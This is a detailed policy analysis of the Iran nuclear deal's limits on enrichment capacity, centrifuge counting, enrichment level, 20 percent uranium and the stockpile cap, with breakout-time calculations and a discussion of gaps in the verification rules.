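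On the evidence, Iran had good reason to want insurance against a fuel cut-off, but a weak case for enriching all of Bushehr's fuel. The most recent refusal it cited concerned the Tehran reactor, whose needs a plant of 1,000 SWU a year could cover. A reserve of finished fuel would have protected Bushehr against an interruption in supply without requiring Iran to mine, enrich or fabricate anything.

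### Why the two methods could not meet

Suppose Iran was right that Bushehr would use 190,000 SWU a year. At about 4,800 SWU per bomb, a plant of that size could produce enough material for 39 bombs a year, or one about every nine days, leaving aside the time to rearrange the cascades. If the plant held enough reactor fuel as UF6 to skip the first step of enrichment, the remaining 994 SWU for each bomb would take less than two days.

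A plant limited by breakout time is much smaller. The deal's 5,060 IR-1s have a capacity of 5,060 SWU a year, and the 190,000 SWU based on reactor demand is about 37.5 times as much. Two drafters could therefore both calculate correctly and propose very different ceilings, if one started from reactor demand and the other from a one-year warning.

Agreeing on Bushehr's real consumption would not have closed the gap between the two sides. A plant sized to the independent estimate of 100,000 SWU would still have a breakout time of under three weeks, which is why Nicoullaud considered differences above that level irrelevant to proliferation. A compromise halfway between 5,060 and 190,000 SWU would not have worked either, because the plant would be too small to supply Bushehr on Iran's figures and could still produce a bomb's worth of uranium in about 18 days.

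Someone drafting a ceiling has to decide early whether to base it on breakout time or declared need. A ceiling based on breakout time means the legitimate need has to be met some other way, which the draft should specify. If the ceiling is based on declared need, breakout time will be whatever the resulting capacity allows, and safety then depends on inspection or on who owns the plant. Glaser and colleagues accepted this for the long run. They proposed that Iran keep its capacity at about the existing level for five years while the parties designed a multinational plant for the region.

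### How the parties left the claim open

The final deal based its ceiling on enrichment capacity on breakout time and did not settle how much capacity Iran needed. In one paragraph of the preface, Iran "envisions" a gradual move to a commercial enrichment programme after the initial limits. In the next, the other parties expect to gain confidence in Iran's intentions over time, and describe the limits as "consistent with practical needs". The deal did not require Iran to withdraw its figure of 190,000 SWU or the other parties to accept it.

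Three provisions made this workable:

- Iran's capacity would stay at 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. This was more than twice what the Tehran and Arak reactors would need, but Iran would have taken about twenty years to enrich one year's fuel for Bushehr with it.
- Fuel would come from abroad. Finished fuel assemblies from Russia did not count towards Iran's 300 kg stockpile limit, and fuel from other suppliers was also exempt if it met certain criteria. The other parties promised to make further fuel for the Tehran reactor available at market prices. For future reactors, the text refers to cooperation that includes "assurance of supply of necessary fuel".
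- Growth would come later, at what the text calls "a reasonable pace". The parties also agreed to support help for Iran in bringing its own fuel up to international standards.

In practice, the view that Bushehr could rely on imported fuel prevailed, although Iran had never conceded that Bushehr should do so. The capacity limit was due to last until January 2026, at least four years after the Russian contract ended, and for those years the arrangement only worked if Bushehr kept using imported fuel. *Iran Tells Russia It Wants To Use Domestic Nuclear Fuel* (Sinaiee, 2021) reports that Bushehr was still running on Russian fuel in December 2021, when Iran told Russia that it wanted to use its own.

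Leaving the claim open helped the parties reach an agreement, but it also let Iran raise the number again whenever it chose. In June 2018, a month after the United States left the deal, Khamenei ordered the atomic energy organization to prepare for 190,000 SWU within the deal's framework (The Iran Primer, 2018).

Kimball and Davenport had suggested allowing more capacity later only if Iran had built new power reactors for which it could not obtain foreign fuel, and had resolved the questions about its past weapons-related experiments. The parties instead tied growth to dates, so Iran would have been free to start expanding in 2026 without showing that any reactor was short of fuel.

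## Counting centrifuges by model and by output

A cap on enrichment capacity can apply to the number of centrifuges or to their output. Inspectors can count centrifuges by walking through the hall, but breakout time depends on output in separative work units (SWU), which inspectors have to measure or estimate. For ten years, the Iran deal let Iran produce enriched uranium with only one model, the IR-1, so capping the number of centrifuges was nearly the same as capping output. Iran planned to bring in better models after that, so the parties also needed a rule for converting output into a number of centrifuges.

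### Why the deal counted machines

In June 2015, a month before the final text, Heinonen and Henderson argued for a ceiling of 5,000 SWU a year on Iran's installed capacity, because capacity depends on the efficiency of the centrifuges as well as their number. But the United States estimated the output of an IR-1 at 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, while Iran put it at 0.66. The ceiling would have allowed 5,000 to 5,600 machines by the American estimate and about 7,600 by the Iranian one, so Iran would have had good reason to insist on the lower figure.

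Negotiators considered cutting the centrifuges' output instead of their number. In early 2014 the United States wanted Iran to reduce its operating centrifuges from nearly 10,000 to fewer than 2,000, according to the Associated Press article *US, Iran discussing nuclear talks compromise over uranium enrichment*. By November the United States and its partners were ready to accept as many as 4,500, but Iran had hardly changed its position. In February 2015 two diplomats told the Associated Press about a possible compromise in which Iran would keep most of its 10,000 machines but repipe the cascades so that they enriched less uranium.

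Iran could have undone this measure by putting the pipes back. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *President Obama Rules Out Extension in Nuclear Talks*, calculated that 10,000 IR-1s restored to 0.8 SWU each could make 20 kg of highly enriched uranium, their figure for one bomb, in about six months. They cited Albright's testimony that even stronger measures to disable centrifuges appeared reversible in less than six months. Inspectors would have reported the repiping quickly, as the Associated Press noted, but Iran would still have had twice as many machines in place as it kept under the final deal.

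The final deal cut the number of machines and also froze their arrangement. Iran could run no more than 5,060 IR-1s in no more than 30 cascades. The machines had to stay in their existing configurations, in units of the Natanz plant that were already operating. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, explains that the official one-year breakout estimate assumed the IR-1's observed performance and Natanz's existing cascades, which were poorly laid out for making highly enriched uranium. If Iran had arranged the same machines in cascades with more stages, it would have wasted less enrichment work in a breakout.

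The cap applied to what the centrifuges could produce, and Iran used very little of that capacity. Heinonen estimated that the permitted centrifuges could make more than 100 kg of enriched uranium a month, while Iran averaged about 4 kg under the deal. The stockpile limit left it little room for more. Inspectors judging capacity from production records alone would have put it at about 4 percent of its real level. A drafter who chooses output as the unit must specify output at full operation.

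### Keeping the count accurate

Iran had 18,472 IR-1s installed before the deal, which let it keep 6,104 in place, including the 1,044 at Fordow. About 12,400 went into storage, more than twice the number left enriching. The cap meant little unless inspectors could tell whether those machines stayed in storage.

Under Annex I of the deal, Iran had to move its surplus centrifuges, including the IR-2ms, into Hall B of the Natanz plant. It also had to remove the UF6 pipework from their cascades, along with its valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters that control the speed of the centrifuge motors. The IAEA could monitor the stored machines and equipment continuously for 15 years, five years longer than the cap lasted. Iran agreed to let the agency use electronic seals that send their status to inspectors.

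Because centrifuges break, the deal let Iran take IR-1s out of storage, but only as one-for-one replacements for IR-1s that had failed or been damaged. The IAEA had to confirm the failure or damage before Iran removed the old machine. Without that check, Iran could have reported working centrifuges as broken, taken replacements from storage and kept both. Requiring the same model also prevented Iran from gradually upgrading the plant through repairs.

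Iran couldn't make new IR-1s as long as it had more than 500 spares. Once the stock fell to 500 or below, it could resume production, but only to bring the stock back up to 500, and no faster than its machines had been failing on average. Iran started with 12,400 spares, so it would have had to lose about 11,900 machines before it could build any more. To reach that point within ten years, it would have had to lose nearly 1,200 a year, or almost a quarter of the machines at Natanz.

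The real reserve may have been much smaller. More than 8,000 of the IR-1s that Iran had installed before the deal had never operated, and Heinonen thought they might have been for show or useful only for parts. He estimated that without them, Iran would have had enough replacements for little more than a year if it had returned to its earlier numbers at Natanz. Annex I doesn't say whether a machine that can't run counts toward the stock. Counting such machines could have left Iran short of working spares while it was still barred from making more, but excluding them could have let it restart production after using thousands fewer machines. A draft that sets a reserve should say what condition the spares must be in.

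The parties also disagreed about centrifuge components. Annex I allowed Iran to make them only "consistent with" its agreed plans, but did not define the phrase. In 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that Iran appeared to be making, or trying to make, more components than it needed for replacements. Inspectors could have counted every complete machine correctly and still missed a growing supply of parts for new ones.

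### Measuring the output of a cascade

The number of centrifuges no longer indicates a plant's capacity once the plant contains several models. Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, date this change to November 2020, when the IAEA reported that Iran had installed a cascade of IR-2ms to produce enriched uranium in the main plant at Natanz. By June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 18,000 centrifuges enriching uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). If they had all been IR-1s, at 0.8 SWU a year each, their total capacity would have been about 14,400 SWU a year. The actual mix of models had a capacity of 54,000 to 72,500 SWU a year, based on Iran Watch's ratings. The IR-1s were 40 percent of the machines but provided only about a tenth of the capacity.

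The parties had expected to need a conversion rule, though under much tighter limits. Annex I required them to agree by Implementation Day on how to measure the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. The Joint Commission's method is dated 14 January 2016, two days before the deadline. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), published it as *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016).

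The procedure sets the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year "based on historic experience", with no further test. For the IR-2m and IR-4, it requires measurements on a working cascade:

1. Iran tells the IAEA the cascade's normal rotor speed, gas flows, temperature and layout. The layout has to be the one that Iran uses for production.
2. The IAEA chooses a cascade at random. It checks that every centrifuge is running and that the valves and settings match Iran's description.
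3. Iran feeds natural uranium into the cascade as UF6 at a constant rate for nine hours before the measurement begins.
4. For the next three hours, Iran collects all the product and tails in containers that were verified as empty.
5. Iran and the IAEA weigh the material. Iran mixes each sample until it is uniform and analyses half of it, and the IAEA analyses the other half in its own laboratory.
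6. They make one run at the normal feed rate, one at 15 percent above it and one at 15 percent below. They then repeat all three on the same cascade.

The six runs take three days in all. The separative work equation then gives the work done in three hours, and multiplying by 2,920 gives the work done in a year. For example, if a cascade of 164 machines produced 46 g of uranium at 3.67 percent and 331 g of tails at 0.3 percent in three hours, it would have done 0.214 SWU. That is about 625 SWU a year, or 3.8 for each machine.

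The rating is the average of only the two runs at the normal feed rate. The procedure doesn't explain the purpose of the other four runs, but they would show whether the cascade could do more work at a different flow. That would be useful to know because Iran chose the normal settings itself and could install more centrifuges if each had a lower rating. However, the rating would stay the same even if the cascade did much better with 15 percent more feed. The IAEA could repeat the test if the data looked abnormal, and could go to the Joint Commission if its measurements didn't match Iran's. Neither remedy clearly applies when both sides correctly measure a cascade that could do more work at other settings.

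Iran was also due to test a small IR-4 cascade in the six months before year ten, without giving the results to the IAEA or the Joint Commission. The first measurement used to decide the number of further cascades would come at the start of year 11, once Iran had installed a full cascade.

### Converting output into a number of machines

The conversion rule was in Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which the parties approved but did not publish. The Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016, and CBS News carried its report, *Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*. The Institute for Science and International Security, which had also seen the plan, then quoted its sections in full.

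During years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, with capacity growing at a roughly even rate. Iran could install 3,500 of the new machines if they were rated at 3.6 SWU or less, and 2,500 if they were rated at 5 SWU or more. Between those ratings, the number was inversely proportional to the rating, so total capacity would stay at about 12,500 SWU. The table applies the rule to several ratings. The last column repeats the baseline breakout calculation, with the same 203 kg of uranium in stock.

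| Rating per machine | Machines allowed | Total SWU a year | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 | 5.5 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 | 4.6 |
| 4.0 | 3,125 | 12,500 | 4.6 |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 4.6 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 3.8 |

The flaw is in the last row, where the number of machines stops falling above 5 SWU, so any further improvement adds to total capacity. At 6 SWU Iran would have 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth more than intended. The Institute pointed out that this gave Iran an incentive to make the rotors spin faster, and that nothing in the plan or the published deal appeared to forbid it.

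Iran was some way from being able to exploit the gap. The Institute put the output achieved in full cascades at 3.7 SWU for the IR-2m and 3.8 for the IR-4, about 80 percent of their theoretical maximum, and considered higher rotor speeds difficult but achievable. Voûte and Lincy report that Iran claimed a nominal 6 SWU for both models. If Iran had reached that level in production, it would have gained 2,500 SWU, about half the capacity of the original 5,060 IR-1s.

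Another clause might have closed the gap by adjusting the number of machines every eight months "on a SWU equivalent basis" if measured performance changed. If Iran's centrifuges tested at 5 SWU and later at 6, this clause alone would have required Iran to reduce 2,500 machines to 2,083, but the conversion rule still allowed 2,500. The text doesn't specify which takes priority, and Iran would have had a strong case for the conversion rule because it was more specific. It would have been simpler to divide 12,500 by the latest rating and set no minimum number of machines.

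A machine rated below its capacity would have caused a bigger error than the missing adjustment above 5 SWU. If a centrifuge capable of 5 SWU had tested at 3.6 because of the settings Iran chose, Iran could have installed 3,500 of them. At full output, they would have provided 17,500 SWU, 40 percent more than intended, and cut the breakout time to 3.3 months. The tests every eight months would have caught this only if Iran had used better settings during a test.

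The plan handled some other details more carefully. It defined the SWU in kilograms of uranium, because the same work is 1.47 times higher when measured in kilograms of UF6. A centrifuge rated at 5 SWU in UF6 terms is rated at only 3.4 SWU in uranium terms, so leaving out the definition could have led to a dispute over 1,000 machines. The plan also counted any IR-1s that Iran kept running, so keeping 1,000 of them, at 1 SWU each, would mean installing 250 fewer new machines rated at 4 SWU.

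The plan was less clear about two cascades of newer models, the IR-6 and IR-8, that Iran would start testing at full scale in year 12. The Institute estimated their combined output at 2,067 SWU and added it to the 12,500, which gave about 14,600 SWU and a breakout time of four months. But the plan described the growth in capacity as "including the capacity of full-scale lead cascades", which could mean that the 12,500 already included them.

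The timing of the limits also caused confusion, which calendar dates would have prevented. Ten years from Implementation Day ended in January 2026, so year 11 should have begun then, but the Associated Press and the Institute both put the start of the expansion in 2027. On their reading, the cap of 5,060 would have expired a year before the schedule meant to replace it began.

US officials disputed the Associated Press's suggestion that the expansion would halve the breakout time to six months. A State Department spokesman said the time would fall gradually and would not reach six months by year 11. The conversion rule supports his timing. If capacity grew evenly from 5,060 to 12,500 SWU over three years, breakout time would be about seven and a half months at the end of year 11 and would fall below six late in year 12. It would still end well below six months, even if Iran followed the rule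 exactly.

### The IR-1's fixed rating

The value of 1.0 SWU for the IR-1 was probably too high. Voûte and Lincy estimated about 0.8 SWU in a cascade, based on production the IAEA had reported. Iran had originally claimed 2 to 3 SWU, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2023). In August 2014 Salehi said the machines yielded less than 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed he was counting in UF6 and converted his figure to 1.3 SWU in uranium terms. The table applies each figure to the 5,060 permitted machines.

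| Estimate | SWU per machine | Total SWU a year | Months to one bomb's worth, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran's figure, reported by Heinonen and Henderson | 0.66 | 3,340 | 17 |
| Voûte and Lincy | 0.8 | 4,050 | 14 |
| Joint Commission procedure | 1.0 | 5,060 | 11 |
| Salehi's remark, converted by Heinonen and Henderson | 1.3 | 6,580 | 9 |

For the ten-year cap, overestimating the IR-1's output was the safer error for the other parties. If the IR-1 produced only 0.8 SWU, Iran had a fifth less capacity than estimated under the deal, and its breakout time was about 14 months, two more than the target. The overestimate also made the later expansion look smaller. The later capacity of 12,500 SWU is 2.5 times the estimated 5,060 SWU, but 3.1 times the 4,050 SWU that the machines probably produced.

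Fixing the rating also meant that improvements to the IR-1 would not count against the cap. The procedure adopted in January 2016 did not test the IR-1, so 5,060 improved machines would still have counted as 5,060. The Belfer Center's guide had said that the measurement procedure would put Iran over the limit if the IR-1 became significantly better. Heinonen and Henderson cited inspection data in which IR-1s occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more, which suggests there was some room for improvement.

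The other parties could still have objected to a rise in output, because the deal describes the limit as applying to "total installed uranium enrichment capacity", and they could have estimated the rise from the IAEA's production figures. But the parties had not agreed on a threshold above which Iran would have to remove machines. They could have added one by testing the IR-1 in the same way as the newer models and reducing the limit of 5,060 machines in proportion if the IR-1's output exceeded 1.0 SWU.

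## Capping the enrichment level and removing the 20 percent uranium

The centrifuge cap limited how much enrichment work Iran could do in a year, but not how far it could enrich a given batch. With enough time, even 5,060 IR-1s could have stockpiled nearly weapon-grade uranium. The deal therefore also capped the enrichment level at 3.67 percent for 15 years. Enriching natural uranium to that level takes most of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons.

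### How much of the work is done at each level

The equations for breakout time also give the share of the work done at each level. Assume natural uranium at 0.711 percent and tails of 0.3 percent at every step. One kilogram at 90 percent then takes 192.9 SWU, and one bomb's worth takes 4,823. If Iran started from uranium at 3.67 percent, each kilogram at 90 percent would need this much feed:

(90 − 0.3) / (3.67 − 0.3) = 26.6 kg

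That feed took 4.66 SWU per kilogram to make, or 124 SWU in all, which is 64 percent of 192.9 SWU. The table repeats the calculation for other enrichment levels.

| Enrichment level | Work per kg | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of work done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 4.66 SWU | 665 kg | 64% | 1,725 SWU |
| 5% | 7.20 SWU | 477 kg | 71% | 1,389 SWU |
| 20% | 38.3 SWU | 114 kg | 90% | 462 SWU |
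| 60% | 125.4 SWU | 38 kg | 98% | 113 SWU |
| 90% | 192.9 SWU | 25 kg | 100% | 0 |

One bomb's worth starts as about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium, but by 20 percent only 114 kg is left to enrich.

The share of the work done at each stage of enrichment depends on the tails. With tails of 1.5 percent, as in the second step of the baseline breakout calculation, 83 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, but Iran would need 1,020 kg of uranium at that level instead of 665 kg.

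Raising the ceiling slightly, to 5 percent, would have cut the breakout time from 11.4 months to 9.3, assuming the baseline's tails and the same 203 kg of uranium in stock. If the 203 kg had been at 20 percent, Iran would have had more than enough for a bomb, and the permitted centrifuges could have finished enriching it in about 24 days. A limit on the weight of the stock therefore does little to prevent a quick breakout unless the enrichment level is also limited.

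### The 3.67 percent ceiling and its verification

The deal gives no reason for the 3.67 percent figure, but that level suits power-reactor fuel. Glaser and colleagues had assumed 3.5 percent for Bushehr's fuel, and under Annex I the rebuilt Arak reactor would also use fuel enriched to at most 3.67 percent.

The ceiling largely kept Iran from making more highly enriched fuel, but it didn't affect the Bushehr reactor, which was running on Russian fuel. In July 2019 Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, nonetheless suggested that Bushehr needed uranium enriched to 5 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

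Inspectors can check an enrichment level without knowing how many centrifuges are running or how good they are. Before the deal, they sent samples from Natanz to laboratories in Austria, a process that could take three weeks or more. For the deal, the IAEA installed an on-line enrichment monitor around the pipes that carry gas to and from the cascades.

The monitor counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at an energy of 186 keV. This count rises with both the enrichment level and the amount of gas in the pipe, as the U.S. Department of Energy explains, so the monitor also measures pressure and temperature to work out the density of the gas, and then calculates the level. It runs unattended and sits outside the cascade halls, according to the paper *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. Seals and special paint reveal tampering. The IAEA kept some laboratory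 sampling because it is more precise.

Fast monitoring matters most when a country already has highly enriched material. A three-week delay is a small part of an 11-month breakout, but it is nearly all of the 24 days Iran would need if it started with enough uranium enriched to 20 percent.

On 7 July 2019 Iran notified the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to as much as 5 percent, above the 3.67 percent ceiling. The next day it reported a level of about 4.5 percent. The monitors showed that same day that the level was above the ceiling, and inspectors also took samples, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The system worked quickly, but Iran had told inspectors what to expect and did not try to deceive them.

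The monitors also depended on Iran's consent. Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, reports that Iran later ordered the monitor's cameras and a flow meter switched off in a dispute with the IAEA. Inspectors would notice such an order at once, but they would lose their continuous record of the plant's output.

### The uranium Iran had already enriched to 20 percent

A cap on new enrichment does not remove uranium already enriched above the cap. Iran had been enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent since 2010 to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor. The United States supplied this 5-megawatt reactor in 1967, originally with highly enriched fuel, according to NTI's *Iran Nuclear Overview*. Al-Monitor (2019) cites a claim that the reactor's medical isotopes help treat as many as 800,000 Iranians.

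The 2013 interim accord dealt first with the 20 percent uranium held as a gas, UF6. Iran diluted 108.4 kg of the gas to no more than 5 percent and fed another 100 kg into a plant that turned it into oxide, according to the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016). Together these amounts contained about 141 kg of uranium, more than the 114 kg listed in the table as enough for one bomb. Iran's roughly 9,900 operating centrifuges could have done the remaining enrichment in about 17 days, not counting time to rearrange the cascades.

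Dilution, unlike conversion to oxide, would force Iran to repeat some of the enrichment. If Iran blended 114 kg of 20 percent uranium with natural uranium, it would get about 512 kg at 5 percent. That is still enough for a bomb if enriched further, but the remaining enrichment would take three times as much work as it would from 20 percent. Dilution therefore gives limited protection unless there is also a cap on the low-enriched uranium it produces.

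Converting uranium to oxide doesn't change its enrichment level. But as VOA points out, uranium can only go through a centrifuge as a gas, so Iran would have to turn the oxide back into UF6 before enriching it further. This would delay Iran only briefly if it had a plant ready to do it. The interim accord therefore allowed "no reconversion line", and the IAEA confirmed that the fuel plant didn't have one.

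By the time of the final deal, Iran had no 20 percent uranium left as UF6 but still had about 230 kg as oxide, including some already made into fuel, according to the Belfer Center. If that figure is the weight of the oxide, the oxide contained about 195 kg of uranium, enough for one bomb and most of another.

Under Annex I, Iran could dispose of the oxide by making it into fuel plates for the Tehran reactor, selling it abroad in exchange for natural uranium, or diluting it to 3.67 percent or less. Scrap unsuitable for fuel plates had to leave the country or be diluted. If Iran later received more 20 percent oxide for fuel, it would have six months to export or dilute any new scrap. For 15 years, Iran could not build or operate a plant for turning plates or scrap back into UF6.

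The amounts of scrap were large enough to need their own rule. According to the IAEA report, from July 2014 Iran used 119.8 kg of oxide to make reactor fuel and produced 19.4 kg of scrap in the process. In autumn 2015 Iran recovered 44.7 kg of usable oxide from solid and liquid scrap to make fuel, but the same recovery work could be the first step towards turning scrap back into gas.

### Partly made fuel plates

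Annex I was unclear about what should happen to fuel plates that Iran had begun but not finished. Their oxide was already mixed with aluminium, but they weren't yet usable fuel, and they weren't necessarily scrap because Iran meant to finish them. The parties settled the question in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2015), dated 24 December, about three weeks before Implementation Day.

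Iran had to send all the partly made plates abroad before Implementation Day, along with small unfinished plates for making medical isotopes. It could get them back only to finish them for the Tehran reactor, in lots containing no more than 5 kg of oxide. The IAEA had to verify that Iran had made each lot into finished fuel or isotope targets before the next one could return.

The decision also required Iran to irradiate the finished fuel in the reactor. For 15 years, Iran had to keep every fuel element in the country radioactive enough to give off at least 1 rem an hour, measured one metre away in air. The decision doesn't state the purpose, but radioactive fuel is more hazardous to take apart, and inspectors can check the requirement with a simple measurement. Iran also had to send any new scrap abroad before or at the same time as it received another lot.

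The Joint Commission also extended the ban on reconversion plants to "any component of a recovery line". Otherwise, Iran could have built parts of a line separately and argued that none of them was a complete plant.

Russia removed the surplus enriched material on 28 December 2015, according to the head of its state nuclear company, cited in World Nuclear News' *The transformation of Iran*. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed on Implementation Day that Iran had made all its uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent into fuel plates, sent it abroad or diluted it. All the fuel Iran had made for the Tehran reactor had been irradiated. The parties later exempted some laboratory residue enriched to 20 percent.

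### Supplying the reactor 5 kg at a time

The Tehran reactor still needed 20 percent fuel, which Iran could no longer make from its own newly enriched uranium. Under Annex I, Iran had to seek a commercial contract for fuel and isotope targets. If Iran couldn't get one, the other parties would supply uranium oxide enriched to 19.75 percent for the rest of the reactor's life. This was just below the limit, because the deal banned Iran from acquiring uranium enriched to 20 percent or above.

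The other parties would deliver this oxide in lots of about 5 kg, each only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had mixed the last lot with aluminium for fuel or made it into targets. The December decision also required Iran to finish the irradiation and remove any new scrap before receiving another 5 kg of 20 percent uranium in any form. To avoid gaps in supply, Iran was to give notice two years before its fuel reserve ran out, and the oxide would be available six months before the end of that period.

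Each 5 kg lot of oxide contains about 4.2 kg of uranium. Iran would have needed 27 lots to collect 114 kg, so stealing one would have gained it very little, and stopping the next delivery would have been easy. The rule limited how much unfinished material Iran held at any time, but not how much fuel the reactor could use over its life.

The arrangement worked at first. In February 2017 an Iranian official confirmed that 5 kg had arrived from Russia (Majidyar, 2017). Russia said in August 2018 that it was preparing a second batch, according to Iran Watch's *Press Release on the Progress of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018). According to the Financial Tribune's *Russia to Deliver 2nd Batch of Enriched Uranium for Tehran Nuclear Reactor*, Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said Iran had sent ten batches to Russia and that each could run the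 reactor for nearly a year. So a batch that was small for making a bomb could still supply the reactor for a reasonably long time.

Kamalvandi also said, in remarks quoted by Israel Hayom (2018), that Iran did not need to make the fuel as long as others sold it, but would feel free to make it if the deal collapsed.

The fuel supply depended on American permission as well as Russian cooperation. In May 2020 the United States announced that, after 60 days' notice, it would end the sanctions waiver covering uranium deliveries for the Tehran reactor and the export of its spent and scrap fuel (Iran Watch's *Keeping the World Safe from Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020)). Without the waiver, companies that delivered fuel or took scrap away could face sanctions, which put both parts of the arrangement at risk. Iran resumed enrichment to 20 percent in 2021 and later went to 60 percent. It had wider reasons,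 but losing the waiver strengthened its argument that it had to make the reactor's fuel itself.

The parties could have protected the reactor from a political dispute by returning more of the material early, as finished fuel, to build a reserve lasting several years. All ten batches together would have held at most about 42 kg of uranium, little more than a third of the amount needed for a bomb, although Iran's other 20 percent fuel would have made the total in the country higher.

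Finished plates aren't completely safe either, because Iran has shown that it can recover uranium from them. Crisis Group reports that the IAEA found Iran had dissolved six unirradiated scrap plates containing 0.43 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 20 percent, extracted the uranium, and converted it into another compound. The amount was tiny, and the compound wasn't UF6.

Someone drafting a similar cap should therefore list every form the restricted material can take, including unfinished products and scrap, and say what happens to each. They should also say who will supply legitimate users if the main supplier withdraws. Measuring the enrichment level at Natanz took one type of monitor and some laboratory samples, but keeping a single small reactor running under the cap required years of deliveries, inspections and sanctions waivers.

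## Capping the stockpile and deciding what counts

Annex I also capped Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg of UF6, "or the equivalent in different chemical forms", because a 3.67 percent ceiling on enrichment alone would have let Iran build up a large stock at that level. With enough of it, Iran could have skipped the first and longer step of a breakout.

The permitted stock of UF6 contains 202.8 kg of uranium, which would yield about 5 kg at weapon grade under the baseline breakout calculation, a fifth of the amount needed for one bomb. Every 100 kg of uranium in stock reduces the enrichment needed for a bomb by 466 SWU, or 1.1 months of work by the 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Those centrifuges would need 13.6 months to produce enough for one bomb if Iran started with no stock, 11.4 months with the permitted stock and 2.4 months with 1,020 kg of uranium or more.

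The cap also limited how long Iran could run its plant at full output. At the rate Heinonen estimated for Natanz, Iran would have gone from an empty stockpile to the cap within three months, and would then have had to dispose of anything more it made.

### Removing the old stock and watching the ore

Before the deal took effect, Iran had more than forty times the permitted amount. Albright (2016), in *Update on Iran’s Stocks of 3.5 Percent Low Enriched Uranium*, reconstructed the total from inspectors' production figures. Iran had 8,518 kg of low-enriched UF6 and had fed another 4,334 kg into the Enriched UO2 Powder Plant at Esfahan, which turned the gas into uranium oxide. Together these held about 8,610 kg of uranium, enough for roughly eight bombs.

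Most of Iran's enriched uranium went to Russia on 28 December 2015. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says Iran had to ship out 25,000 pounds, or 11.3 tonnes. According to Albright, Russia gave a detailed breakdown to the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, but nobody had published it by May 2016. His own estimate adds 8,518 kg of UF6 to 2,676 kg of uranium in oxide, for a total of 11.2 tonnes. He acknowledges that this mixes two units. Including the oxygen in the oxide raises the total to about 11.55 tonnes, or 25,500 pounds, which is close to the official figure. None of these totals can be compared directly with the 300 kg cap. The shipment contained about 8.4 tonnes of uranium itself, while the cap allowed 0.2 tonnes.

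Annex I let Iran dispose of any excess either by selling it abroad in return for natural uranium or by diluting it to the natural level. Diluting 1 kg from 3.67 percent takes 7.2 kg of depleted uranium at 0.3 percent, which is exactly the amount of tails left over from enriching it. Dilution to the natural level therefore reverses all the enrichment work. The think tank FDD (2026) points out that most dilution processes aim to leave uranium fit for enriching again or making into fuel. Uranium diluted to the natural level is also fit for these uses, but Iran would have had to start enriching it again from the beginning, so this dilution was as effective as export at preserving breakout time.

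The deal did not cap natural uranium, but the IAEA was to track it for 25 years from the ore mills onwards. Iran agreed to let inspectors check that all the ore concentrate it produced or bought went to the conversion plant at Esfahan, or to any later conversion plant, and to give them the information they needed to verify how much it produced and held. The tracking was mainly a safeguard against a hidden enrichment plant.

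Making enough material for one bomb takes about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium on the baseline assumptions, or 5.5 tonnes if Iran left only 0.3 percent in the tails throughout. Heinonen estimated that Iran's mills produced about 70 tonnes a year, so to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth, inspectors would have had to notice that 8 to 12 percent of a year's output was missing.

In February 2017 the IAEA verified that 125.4 tonnes of natural uranium had arrived in Iran and been transferred to Esfahan. Russia had supplied it in exchange for Iranian heavy water. Once enriched, it would be enough for about 15 bombs. Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, objected that Iran had no civil need for it. The import didn't shorten the breakout time at Natanz, because Iran already had enough uranium there and was limited by its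 enrichment capacity. But it increased the amount of uranium that inspectors had to keep from reaching a hidden plant.

Albright reported that Iran was also running its centrifuges without adding to the capped stock, by enriching depleted uranium up to the natural level. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, considered this a loophole and wanted the Joint Commission to ban it. The practice would have given Iran more natural uranium, but enriching that uranium further would have taken as much work as enriching any other natural uranium.

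### What did not count

The cap could not have covered reactor fuel, because the Bushehr reactor uses about 27 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, 133 times the limit. Annex I therefore exempted Russian fuel, as well as other foreign-made assemblies if both the supplier and the Iranian authority certified that they met international standards.

For fuel made in Iran, a technical working group of the Joint Commission also had to agree that the fuel, and any intermediate product, "cannot be readily reconverted into UF6". Under the annex, fuel could meet this condition, for example, by containing impurities such as burnable poisons, which absorb neutrons, or by being in a chemical form that is hard to turn back into UF6 without dissolving and purifying it. The group had a year to develop objective criteria, and inspectors would then check that Iran followed the approved manufacturing process.

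This test applied to future fuel. Annex I had no corresponding rule for low-enriched uranium already in waste or for hold-up, the uranium that stays behind in a plant's pipes and tanks. Read literally, the phrase "the equivalent in different chemical forms" included both.

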